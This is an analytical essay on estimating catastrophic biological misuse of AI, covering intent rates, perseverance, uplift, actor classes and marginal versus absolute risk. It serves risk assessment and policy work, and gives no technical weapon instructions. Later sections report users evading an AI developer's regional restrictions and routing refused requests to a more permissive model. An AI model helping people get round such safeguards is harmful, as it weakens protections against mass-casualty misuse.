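# How estimates of catastrophic biological misuse of AI depend on assumptions about attackers and uplift

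## What an estimate of catastrophic misuse contains

An estimate of catastrophic biological misuse is a forecast of how likely someone is to cause mass death with a biological weapon, how many people would die, and how much of that harm an AI system would add. AI developers use such estimates to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and governments and outside researchers use them to judge those decisions. The results differ widely, largely because nobody can observe the main inputs, so every estimator must make assumptions about the people who might attempt an attack.

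Developers can observe how their models do on tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used a version of its model Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on the graders' rubric, against 25% for those who had only the internet, though every participant made critical errors. The trial is good evidence that the model helps people plan, but it provides no evidence about how many people want such a plan or would stay with it for months. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to tell from such scores how much a model would help a real attacker, because the company doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, experts disagree about the importance of hands-on skill, and the company has to test on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

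Righetti (2025) starts from the same gap in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI. He asks how much more likely a major epidemic becomes if a study finds that an AI system enables 10% more science graduates to carry out a difficult piece of virology. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and add that a limit on capability can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. A developer who acts on a test score alone is therefore still making unstated assumptions about attackers.

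### The basic formula

To get from ability to risk, estimators multiply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the usual form:

**Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds**

Analysts estimate the harm from each route to an attack, once with AI and once without, and add up the differences to get the harm that AI adds.

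In an invented country, two million people have the training to attempt a biological attack. The estimator first picks a *threat actor*, the person, group or state that wants to cause the harm, described by motive, skill, money and time. Here it is a lone science graduate with some savings. The *intent rate* is the share of able people who would try in a given year. If it is one in a million, two people start each year. *Perseverance* is the share still working on the attempt after a given time. If the work takes a year and half of those who start keep at it that long, there is one serious attempt a year.

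Suppose there is one such attempt a year, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the AI system, and a success kills a million people. The *baseline* is then 1 × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. This figure is the *expected harm*, which is probability multiplied by damage. It is an average over many years, about one in a thousand of which would have a million deaths and the rest none.

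If an AI system raises the chance of success to three in a thousand, the *uplift*, or the increase in the actor's chance of success due to AI, is two in a thousand. Expected harm rises to 3,000 deaths a year, of which AI accounts for 2,000. Some writers use "uplift" more broadly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), for instance, uses it for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it.

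The estimator is unsure that the baseline chance is one in a thousand. She might put a 90% chance on its being between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. With the other inputs fixed, her *90% credible interval* for baseline harm, the range she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 100 to 10,000 deaths a year. She can also do a *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing an input to see how much the result, or a decision based on it, changes. If a tenth of would-be attackers persevere instead of half, baseline deaths fall from 1,000 to 200 a year.

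A developer might have promised stronger safeguards for any model that doubles such a graduate's chance of success. That promise contains a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, usually for a named kind of actor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. *CB-1* concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. *CB-2* concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop novel weapons. Anthropic's earlier wording of CB-2 referred to moderately resourced actors.

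In the example, AI changes only the chance of success. This is a simplification, since AI could also draw in people who would otherwise not have tried, or make a successful attack worse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar formula to cyberattacks, with separate terms for the number of attackers and the number of attempts. Across its nine modelled scenarios, the increase in risk came from all the factors rather than any single one. Those results are tentative and concern another field, but they are a reason to check every term in biological estimates too.

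### Why the past does not supply the numbers

Estimates of harm from cybercrime can start from a count of reported cases. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, and Anterola and colleagues use these figures as a lower bound. There is no comparable count for biological attacks. Anthropic notes that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties. No deliberate release has caused a large epidemic.

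A record with no deliberate epidemics rules out very little. If the true chance of one were 1% a year, fifty years would still pass without one about 60% of the time. If the chance were 0.01% a year, this would happen 99.5% of the time. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic therefore favour the lower figure only slightly, although the two figures imply a hundredfold difference in expected harm. The same difficulty makes forecasts hard to grade afterwards. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little signal.

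The second problem, which matters more for AI, is that a few attempts with a fair chance of success leave the same record as more attempts with a tiny chance. According to Righetti, the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. An AI system that reduces the difficulty could increase both the number of attempts and their success if difficulty is the main deterrent, but it would have much less effect if hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. The record is not enough to tell which is true, and it comes almost entirely from a world without capable AI.

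Anterola and colleagues set out the formula for biology but decline to estimate the number of attempts or the harm, because they find the evidence too thin for a defensible limit. Righetti estimates these quantities from case studies, comparisons from other fields and expert judgement, and reports wide intervals. Leaving the numbers out avoids false precision, but a rough estimate with its assumptions stated is more useful, because a developer still has to release the model or hold it back, and either choice implies a view of the missing numbers.

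### Why a small probability can matter

An attack that kills 100 people and has a 10% chance of happening each year accounts for 10 expected deaths a year. An epidemic that kills five million and has a 0.1% chance accounts for 5,000, despite being a hundred times less likely. Anthropic says it puts biological threats with pandemic potential first partly because their consequences make expected harm substantial even if attempts are few. Righetti's baseline for epidemics caused by lone attackers, before any help from advanced AI, is a 0.15% chance a year, which comes to about 2,000 expected deaths.

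Expected harm in this field often depends on the worst outcomes, which also have the least evidence behind them. For example, if nine in ten successful releases each killed 1,000 people and the tenth killed ten million, the average would be about a million deaths per successful release, almost all of them from the tenth. Publishing only the average hides this, so estimates should also give the probability and the range of possible deaths.

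### Ability, users and safeguards

People who argue about AI and biology often conflate three questions: what the model can do, who would use it to do harm, and how much risk remains after safeguards. Tests measure the model's ability but provide almost no information about its users, and assumptions about those users can outweigh everything else in an estimate.

Two estimators in the invented country agree that the model raises an attack's chance of success by two in a thousand, and both expect a successful attack to cause a million deaths. They disagree about the people who might attempt an attack.

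| | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| People able to attempt an attack | 2 million | 2 million |
| Intent rate per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Perseverance | 50% | 10% |
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 0.01 |
| Uplift | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if an attempt succeeds | 1 million | 1 million |
| **Expected deaths per year added by AI** | **2,000** | **20** |

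The two estimates differ by a factor of 20 in the intent rate and a factor of 5 in perseverance, so their results differ by a factor of 100. Further biology tests would not narrow this gap, because the disagreement is about how often people form such intentions and how long they keep to them. The answers will also vary with the kind of actor, which is why CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises assessing specific actors and scenarios individually. CSET's explainer adds that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI, so the baseline risk is above zero.

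A further multiplier accounts for safeguards. Anterola and colleagues set it at 1 for a model that anyone can reach through a public service, below 1 for a model with restricted access, and above 1 for an openly downloadable model, since users can copy it and strip out its protections. If restrictions cut exposure to a quarter, the first estimator's 2,000 added deaths become 500. The quarter is also an assumption. Anterola and colleagues describe the multipliers in their cyber estimate as priors without a cited source, and say that independent audits should replace them.

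Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not covered one stream of traffic for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). As a result, the company raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The lapse showed that Anthropic had overestimated its protection, but gave it no new information about what its models could do or what attackers wanted.

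### Marginal and absolute risk

Everything so far compares a world with AI to one without it. A developer can also compare its model with those that others already offer. Anthropic distinguishes *marginal risk*, the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, from *absolute risk*, the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose other companies' models have already raised the chance of success in the invented country from 1 to 2.9 in a thousand, and a new model raises it to 3. The new model's marginal risk is then 100 expected deaths a year, while the absolute risk from AI is 2,000.

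The choice of baseline can therefore change a figure twentyfold, and developers do not all choose the same one. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of published safety policies, finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind they use. If each release only has to look acceptable compared with the previous one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Ten successive models that each multiply the chance of success by 1.1 would together multiply it by about 2.6.

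*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the use of marginal risk to justify unacceptable risk-taking. It argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share should be a third to a tenth of the total risk. This does not hold in general, because an attacker whom one company turns away may go to another. Withdrawing any single model might therefore prevent very little harm, even if the models together cause a great deal. Marginal risk is a fair guide to what one company can change by acting alone, but it is a badly misleading measure of the danger the public faces, so a developer that reports it should also report the absolute risk.

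### What counts as catastrophic

Estimators also disagree about how much harm counts as catastrophic. The lowest thresholds in common use come from two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the highest are on the scale of a pandemic.

| Where the line appears | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
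| Righetti | Epidemic | More than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a transmissible pathogen |
| Righetti | Catastrophic outcome | For example, more than 100,000 deaths |
| OpenAI's safety framework, as Righetti cites it | Severe harm | $100 billion in damage |
| Anthropic, for novel weapons | Catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic's risk report quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19, more than 100,000 times the number in the state laws. One person can therefore consistently put the yearly chance of a biological "catastrophe" at 1% using SB 53's definition and at 0.01% if the word means an event on the scale of COVID-19.

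The unit of an estimate can also mislead. Righetti compares OpenAI's $100 billion with an average of about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $8 million per death, while SB 53 counts deaths from a single incident. An expected harm of 12,000 deaths a year could mean a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 1.2 million people, or an attack every year that kills 12,000, and a government would prepare for those two very differently.

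## Motivation: how many people would try

Nobody can measure an intent rate directly, because people who want to start an epidemic rarely announce it and those who try and give up usually leave no trace. Estimates rely on past attacks, general terrorism data and expert judgement. Governments can also use secret intelligence.

### Where an intent rate comes from

The simplest method is to divide the number of past attempts by the number of people who could have made one, and by the number of years. Olvera's article *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Nobody died in its other examples, which include a food poisoning attack meant to influence a local election.

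If the 2001 letters are the only serious attempt in 25 years, there were on average 0.04 attempts a year. The number of people capable of an attempt is harder to estimate. Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice the work.

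The intent rate is 2 in a million a year if there are 20,000 able people, and 800 in a million if there are 50. Both rates fit the same historical record, but if AI enables another million people to attempt an attack, the lower rate implies 2 more attempts a year and the higher one 800. This is only an illustration, since the 2001 letters did not involve a virus. The figure of 800 is not credible, because it applies a rate found among a few dozen specialists to a much larger group. Any estimate in which AI enlarges the pool of able people risks the same mistake.

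Data on terrorism in general provide more cases. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, found 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which killed nine people in total. The database lists roughly 200,000 attacks for that period, so about one in 6,000 was biological. Multiplying this share by the number of people who plot mass killings gives an estimate of how many would try a biological attack. This method is weak because someone who posts a contaminated letter may have little in common with someone who wants a pandemic.

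Both methods miss plots that the police stopped quietly. Security services know about some of these, but outsiders can only guess how many there are. If the public hears of one serious plot in five, the true number is five times the published count. Even the services are unlikely to know about a person who worked alone for a month and then lost interest.

Expert surveys avoid the shortage of cases but are hard to interpret. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts put a 50% chance on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. One outcome cannot show that a 50% forecast was wrong. The outcome is also unclear, because insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2007 and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts. The survey also asked about attacks, not attempts. An expert who expects many hopeless attempts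 and one who expects a few competent ones could give the same answer, so a survey meant to inform an intent rate should ask about attempts and attacks separately.

### Why so few people have tried

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that anyone thinking about terrorism should begin by asking why it is so rare. He answers that most people don't want to commit it, and that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

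The practitioners whom Olvera interviewed add that biological weapons are poorly suited to most purposes. An attacker can't aim a virus or decide when it takes effect, and a government that vaccinates its own people beforehand reveals its plan. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, faster and more predictable. On this view, people who want to do harm almost never choose a pathogen, because another weapon is more likely to achieve their goal.

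If they are right, uplift may change few people's choices. Suppose a conventional attack has a 50% chance of success and a biological one 0.1%. Attackers who weigh both the chance of success and how much they value it will choose the biological attack only if they value its success more than 500 times as much as that of the conventional attack. If AI raises the biological attack's chance to 1%, that threshold falls to 50 times. The uplift therefore changes the choices only of people whose valuation falls between those two thresholds, and there may be very few of them.

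Olvera argues that AI also makes the other weapons easier to use, so it doesn't yet change the calculation much. This is only partly convincing, because AI can at most double the success rate of a method that already works half the time, but could raise the rate of one that almost never works by a much larger factor. Even if AI made the conventional attack certain to succeed, the ratio in the example would still fall from 500 to 100.

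The practitioners' reasons also apply best to attackers with a political goal. Someone who wants as many deaths as possible, anywhere, may not mind that a virus cannot be targeted. Such people are presumably very rare, but they matter most to an estimate of epidemic risk.

The rival explanation is that more people would have tried if they had thought they could succeed. Ken McCallum, Director General of the British security service MI5, gave this some support when answering questions after his annual speech on 13 October 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had not found them easy to get, and he feared that AI could give less sophisticated attackers more capability if safeguards fail.

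This suggests that the wish is more common than the attempts. However, McCallum didn't say how many terrorists had this wish or how many of them had started work on a weapon, and he grouped biological weapons with two other kinds. In the speech, he gave more weight to the misuse of AI for biological weapons than to any other form of AI misuse, but he called it "not yet realised". CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* leaves out those three words when it quotes the warning. The terrorists whom MI5 has caught using AI were trying to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and McCallum mentioned drones in this context.

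McCallum also said that 30 years of assessing threats had made him hard to alarm, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). His experience is a good reason to take his judgement seriously, but outsiders can't check the intelligence behind it. MI5 still has to deal with attempts at mass-casualty attacks, according to the summary of the speech in NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*, so there are people in Britain who want to kill many others at once. The dispute is over whether they use other weapons because they prefer them or because they have no alternative.

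Some evidence suggests that difficulty isn't the only reason there are so few attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer, yet attacks have remained extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, says there that people with the skills to use a biological weapon don't necessarily want to.

Over 25 years, 10,000 new graduates a year add up to roughly 3 million person-years, and none of these graduates is known to have carried out a fatal biological attack. By a common rule of thumb, zero events in 3 million person-years are compatible with any rate up to about 1 in a million per person per year. The rate of attempts could be higher, because this bound covers only attacks that killed someone. The bound is also too strict, because most of these graduates never learned to work with dangerous pathogens. The evidence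 rules out a large number of biologists intent on murder, but it is compatible with an intent rate of either 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million.

Both explanations are probably true of different people. Organised groups with political aims have good reasons to prefer other weapons even if AI makes biological ones easier to make. The few who want an epidemic for its own sake are more likely to be deterred by the difficulty.

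### How the two explanations change the forecast

In the invented country, AI raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. This uplift adds 2,000 expected deaths a year if the intent rate is a constant 1 in a million, but only 100 if the rate is 1 in 20 million.

If difficulty deters people, the intent rate can't be a constant. It has to depend on the chance of success that would-be attackers think they have. A simple way to write this is:

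**Intent rate with AI = intent rate without AI × (perceived chance with AI ÷ perceived chance without AI)ᵉ**

The exponent *e* measures how strongly people respond to their perceived chance. If it is 0, the intent rate is constant. If it is 1, tripling the perceived chance triples the number of people who start. The table assumes that people judge their chances correctly, so the ratio in brackets is 3.

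| Exponent *e* | People who start each year | Serious attempts each year | Expected deaths a year with AI | Deaths added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 5,200 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 27,000 | 26,000 |

When difficulty affects how many people try, uplift raises both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. An estimator who holds the intent rate constant when the true exponent is 1 understates the harm that AI adds by a factor of four. The error grows with uplift. If AI raised the chance of success tenfold, a constant rate would give 9,000 added deaths, while an exponent of 1 would give 99,000.

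The formula can't hold without limit, since the number of people who try can't exceed the number who want an epidemic. A past record of two attempts a year could mean that only two people a year want one and both try, in which case the exponent is 0 however easy the task becomes. The same record could also mean that 200 want one and 1% of them try, in which case the number who try could grow a great deal.

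Would-be attackers act on their perceived chance of success, which may be wrong. Suppose the exponent is 1 and publicity convinces people that AI has tripled their chance of success when their actual chance is unchanged. Serious attempts then rise from one to three a year, and expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 3,000. A real tripling of the chance of success would add as many deaths if the number of attempts stayed the same. A capability that would-be attackers don't know about doesn't affect how many of them try.

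Righetti assumes something in between. In his AI scenario, the intent rate doubles for two of his three groups, while the share of those groups with the necessary skill rises about tenfold. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. Little in the historical record could confirm or refute that number, because nobody recorded how past would-be attackers judged their chances.

### Whether skill and murderous intent go together

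Many estimates multiply the share of people who have the skill by the share who have the intent, which assumes that the two are independent. If 1 person in 1,000 has the skill and 1 in a million has the intent, then 1 in a billion has both, or about eight people in the world. The expected number rises to about 80 if skilled people are ten times as likely as others to have the intent, and falls to about one if they are a tenth as likely.

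Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader foretold an apocalyptic war, shows one way the assumption can fail. The group recruited science graduates and set them to work on biological and chemical weapons. After its biological attacks failed, it turned to the nerve agent sarin, with which it killed 14 people and severely injured 50 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack's immediate purpose was apparently to disrupt an expected police raid. The group had the intent first and then sought people with the skill. A calculation that treats individuals as independent would miss how one leader's aims gave a whole team of trained people a murderous project. The move to sarin is also an example of the substitution that Olvera's practitioners describe, although it followed failure with biology rather than a lack of interest in it.

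In the case of the anthrax letters, which killed five people, skill probably came before motive. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent them alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Investigators suggested that he wanted to revive support for a vaccine programme he had worked on, in which case his motive grew out of the same work that gave him the skill. Some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin, which someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to write. The case is evidence that a trained scientist may carry out a biological attack, but weak evidence that one would try to start an epidemic.

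Both cases suggest that skill and intent coincide more often than chance would predict. But they are famous because the attackers killed people, which requires both skill and intent. People with only one of the two don't appear in such a sample.

Independence matters less if AI can replace the skill, because the relevant figure is then the intent rate in the whole population. At 1 in a million, that is 8,000 people worldwide instead of eight. This is an upper limit for the example, since it assumes that AI replaces all the skill and that everyone with the intent acts on it. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if there were an easy way to kill millions, one of them would sooner or later use it.

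### Attackers who choose and adapt

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree, a branching diagram that assigns a probability to every step, including the terrorists' own decisions. A National Academies committee objected in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that terrorists observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims, so their decisions are not random events like the failure of a valve. The committee recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the flaws.

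Suppose, for example, that attackers have two routes, A with a 10% chance of success and B with 8%. An analyst believes 70% of them choose A and the rest choose B, so the average chance of success is 9.4%. A new defence then cuts the chance on route A to 1%. If the analyst leaves the 70% unchanged, the average falls to 3.1% and the defence appears to prevent two-thirds of successful attacks. If attackers notice the defence and all switch to B, the average is 8% and the defence prevents only about one in seven.

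*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) went further, arguing that even a well-calibrated defender can misjudge the risk, because attackers may know things the defender doesn't and can investigate their options before committing. If ten methods each have an independent 10% chance of being workable, a defender might put the chance of a successful attack at 10%. But an attacker who can find out beforehand which methods work has about a 65% chance of success, because only one of the ten has to work. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that hold up across a range of beliefs the attackers might have.

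Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) had already replied to the National Academies in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defending probabilistic methods as one useful tool among several. A probability can express the analyst's uncertainty about what terrorists will decide without implying that they decide at random. The alternatives also need assumptions. To model a calculating adversary, the analyst must specify what the adversary wants and knows, which is hard to establish.

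The defence works well for estimates of present risk. An analyst who thinks that about one person a year will make a serious attempt can reasonably use that number. But a fixed intent rate is less reliable for estimating the effects of a change, because the change may affect how many people try. Estimates of AI misuse are almost always of this second kind, since AI developers need to compare a world with a new capability to one without it.

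### What an AI company can see of intent

AI developers see requests that police do not, but it may be hard to tell from their records how many users intend harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026), a threat intelligence report, includes five cases of people using Anthropic's model Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins and venoms. The users were working scientists, most with links to state institutions or programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

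All five cases involved people who got around restrictions on where Anthropic offers its models. This is weak evidence of harmful intent, because a scientist in an excluded country has to hide her location to use Claude even for harmless work. In one case, a researcher also told Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That is stronger evidence, though researchers can have other reasons for secrecy, and this one presented the work as largely therapeutic.

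Anthropic says it can't simply read intent from requests, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. It adds that people who openly state a wish to do harm are usually not very sophisticated, while capable attackers can present their work as ordinary research. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, similarly says that users rarely ask outright for help with a biological weapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

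Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The intent in such a programme belongs to the people who direct it, so estimating the share of scientists who intend harm would be meaningless. An estimator should instead ask whether a given state has decided to run an offensive programme.

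Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. These findings can't be used to calculate an intent rate, because the search covered only activity linked to those institutions and established no weapons attempts. The five cases aren't representative either, because Anthropic chose to publish its most notable ones. They also contain no information about lone attackers, the subject of many risk estimates.

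Anthropic's cases contain evidence that users adapt to its safeguards. In one, the operator of a research platform arranged for a competitor's more permissive model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. An estimate that assumed the operator got no help whenever Claude refused would therefore have overstated the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic concludes that state-linked groups routinely evade its controls to do research with both civilian and military uses, but says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude.

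Some press accounts went further than Anthropic did. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* includes the disclaimer about intent but misapplies another caveat. Anthropic had written that tests of its models are evidence of capability and can't demonstrate real-world use, but CBS News applied this to the five cases. An estimator who relied on the Washington Examiner could count five attempts to build a weapon, although Anthropic had not claimed there were any.

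## Resources and effort: what attackers can spend and how long they persist

Besides intent, an attacker needs money, skilled people and time. Estimators can't know what each would-be attacker has, so they sort attackers into classes and make assumptions about each class.

### Classes of actor

Righetti distinguishes five classes, drawing on criteria from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

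| Class | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | One to five, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic, at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | One to five with relevant doctorates | Possibly a university's | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million |
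| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates, perhaps with links to a state | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team, probably with links to a state | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion |

The two classes of individuals have the same budget, and the budgets of the three groups overlap, so the classes differ mainly in skill and facilities. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people like those in the first row, while CB-2 concerns teams in lower rows.

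A million dollars is a large budget for a handful of people. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000, adjusted for inflation, on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Righetti assumes a smaller budget, counting only people who could raise somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000. He estimates that about 60% of American science graduates could, with a 90% credible interval of 20% to 85%. If money were no obstacle, the number of graduates able to attempt an attack would be two-thirds higher on his central estimate, and five times as high at the low end of the interval. Either change is modest compared with the uncertainty in other inputs, which spans factors of ten or a hundred.

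### What money has bought

Large budgets have achieved less than one might expect. Righetti quotes estimates from political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme, Iraq $80 million, the United States $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on chemical and biological weapons together, out of a fortune of $500 million to $2 billion.

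Aum's budget places it among the somewhat capable groups. It spent twice as much as South Africa and had trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed. Experts whom Righetti interviewed cited a study of the group by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and colleagues, and pointed to poor laboratory conditions as a plausible cause of one failure. Aum could easily have afforded better equipment, but its members also had to know good laboratory practice and follow it.

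Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is largely about organisation. According to a Eukaryote Writes Blog review of her book, she stresses incentives, the exchange of ideas between teams, and close links between the phases of a project. Secrecy damages all three. When few people are allowed to know about a programme, senior managers have to trust what their subordinates report, and scientists can't easily ask outsiders for help. The reviewer finds her account persuasive but has not checked the history.

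She also stresses tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, agrees in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. He says people learn laboratory work almost by apprenticeship, as they would a trade, and that having the instructions doesn't mean you can carry them out. Some of Righetti's sources object that much of the evidence for tacit knowledge comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since.

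The history is a good reason not to assume that an actor's chance of success rises in proportion to its budget. It is weaker evidence that well-funded programmes are harmless. The review concludes that the five programmes produced little of military value, but such a programme can still make something lethal. In 1979, an accidental release from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

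If organisation and secrecy were the main obstacles, AI might help in a way that money did not. If a system let three people do the work of thirty, there would be fewer people to coordinate and fewer who could reveal the project. Nobody has shown that current systems can do this for such a project, but an estimate that treats AI as equivalent to a larger budget would leave out the possibility.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

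Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people in the world have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for an attempt. He estimates that 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people also have enough money. He thinks about 20% of these doctorate holders (30,000 people) and 1% of the graduates (200,000 people) could make a known virus under good laboratory conditions, though almost none of them want to.

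If AI raised both percentages by ten points, there would be 15,000 more capable doctorate holders, a 50% increase, and 2 million more capable graduates, an elevenfold increase. This is why many estimates concentrate on weak actors. There are many of them, and because most would fail today, help can greatly improve their chances.

Strong actors have less to gain from help but can do more harm. Raising a state team's chance of success by one percentage point adds 100,000 expected deaths if its weapon would kill 10 million people. A weak actor whose weapon would kill 1 million people would need a ten-point increase to add as many expected deaths. An estimate that covers only lone attackers therefore leaves out part of the risk, and Righetti suggests reading his own estimate as a lower bound on the total.

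Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model to weigh many weak actors against a few strong ones. An attack in their model is a chain of *N* steps, and an actor has to pass every one. The chance of passing a step depends on the actor's power along an S-shaped curve: it is close to zero for the weakest, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest. Power follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in power reduces the number of actors by the same factor. If every step is equally hard and independent of the others, then:

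**Expected successes from actors of a given power = number of such actors × (chance of passing one step)ᴺ**

In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 weak actors make an attempt for every strong team that does. Each strong team has a 90% chance of passing each step, and each weak actor has a 10% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by the strong team | Expected successes by 100,000 weak actors | Weak actors' share of successes |
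|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 10 | 94% |

With seven steps, the attacker is likely to be the strong team, even though weak actors outnumber it 100,000 to one. With five steps, it is probably a weak actor. The number of steps, *N*, has this effect because each extra step eliminates nine-tenths of the weak actors' successes but only one-tenth of the strong team's. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same general result, that a powerful actor is the likelier source of an attack when the chain is long, but weaker ones can quickly overtake it as the chain gets shorter.

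The hardest step matters most when the steps differ in difficulty. An attacker with a 90% chance of completing each of six steps and a 1% chance of completing the seventh would succeed about once in 190 attempts. Making the six easy steps certain would nearly double that rate, while raising the seventh from 1% to 10% would multiply it by ten.

Putting even one actor in the wrong class can also change the result substantially. If one of the 100,000 weak actors is as capable as the strong team, the weak actors' expected number of successes with seven steps rises from 0.01 to 0.49. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed emphasised that novices vary widely in talent and that a few may learn fast. An estimator who uses one average chance for a whole class overlooks these people, who may account for most of the class's successes.

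Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that a weapon capable of global catastrophe has to be new to the defenders and able to spread across large areas. How a new organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, so a designer can't calculate it and has to run slow and expensive tests. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it. On this view, only well-resourced actors who intend harm could succeed, and AI would not change this because it would not supply the data they lack. He recommends that governments look for the large programmes such work requires and relax attempts to control access for everyone else.

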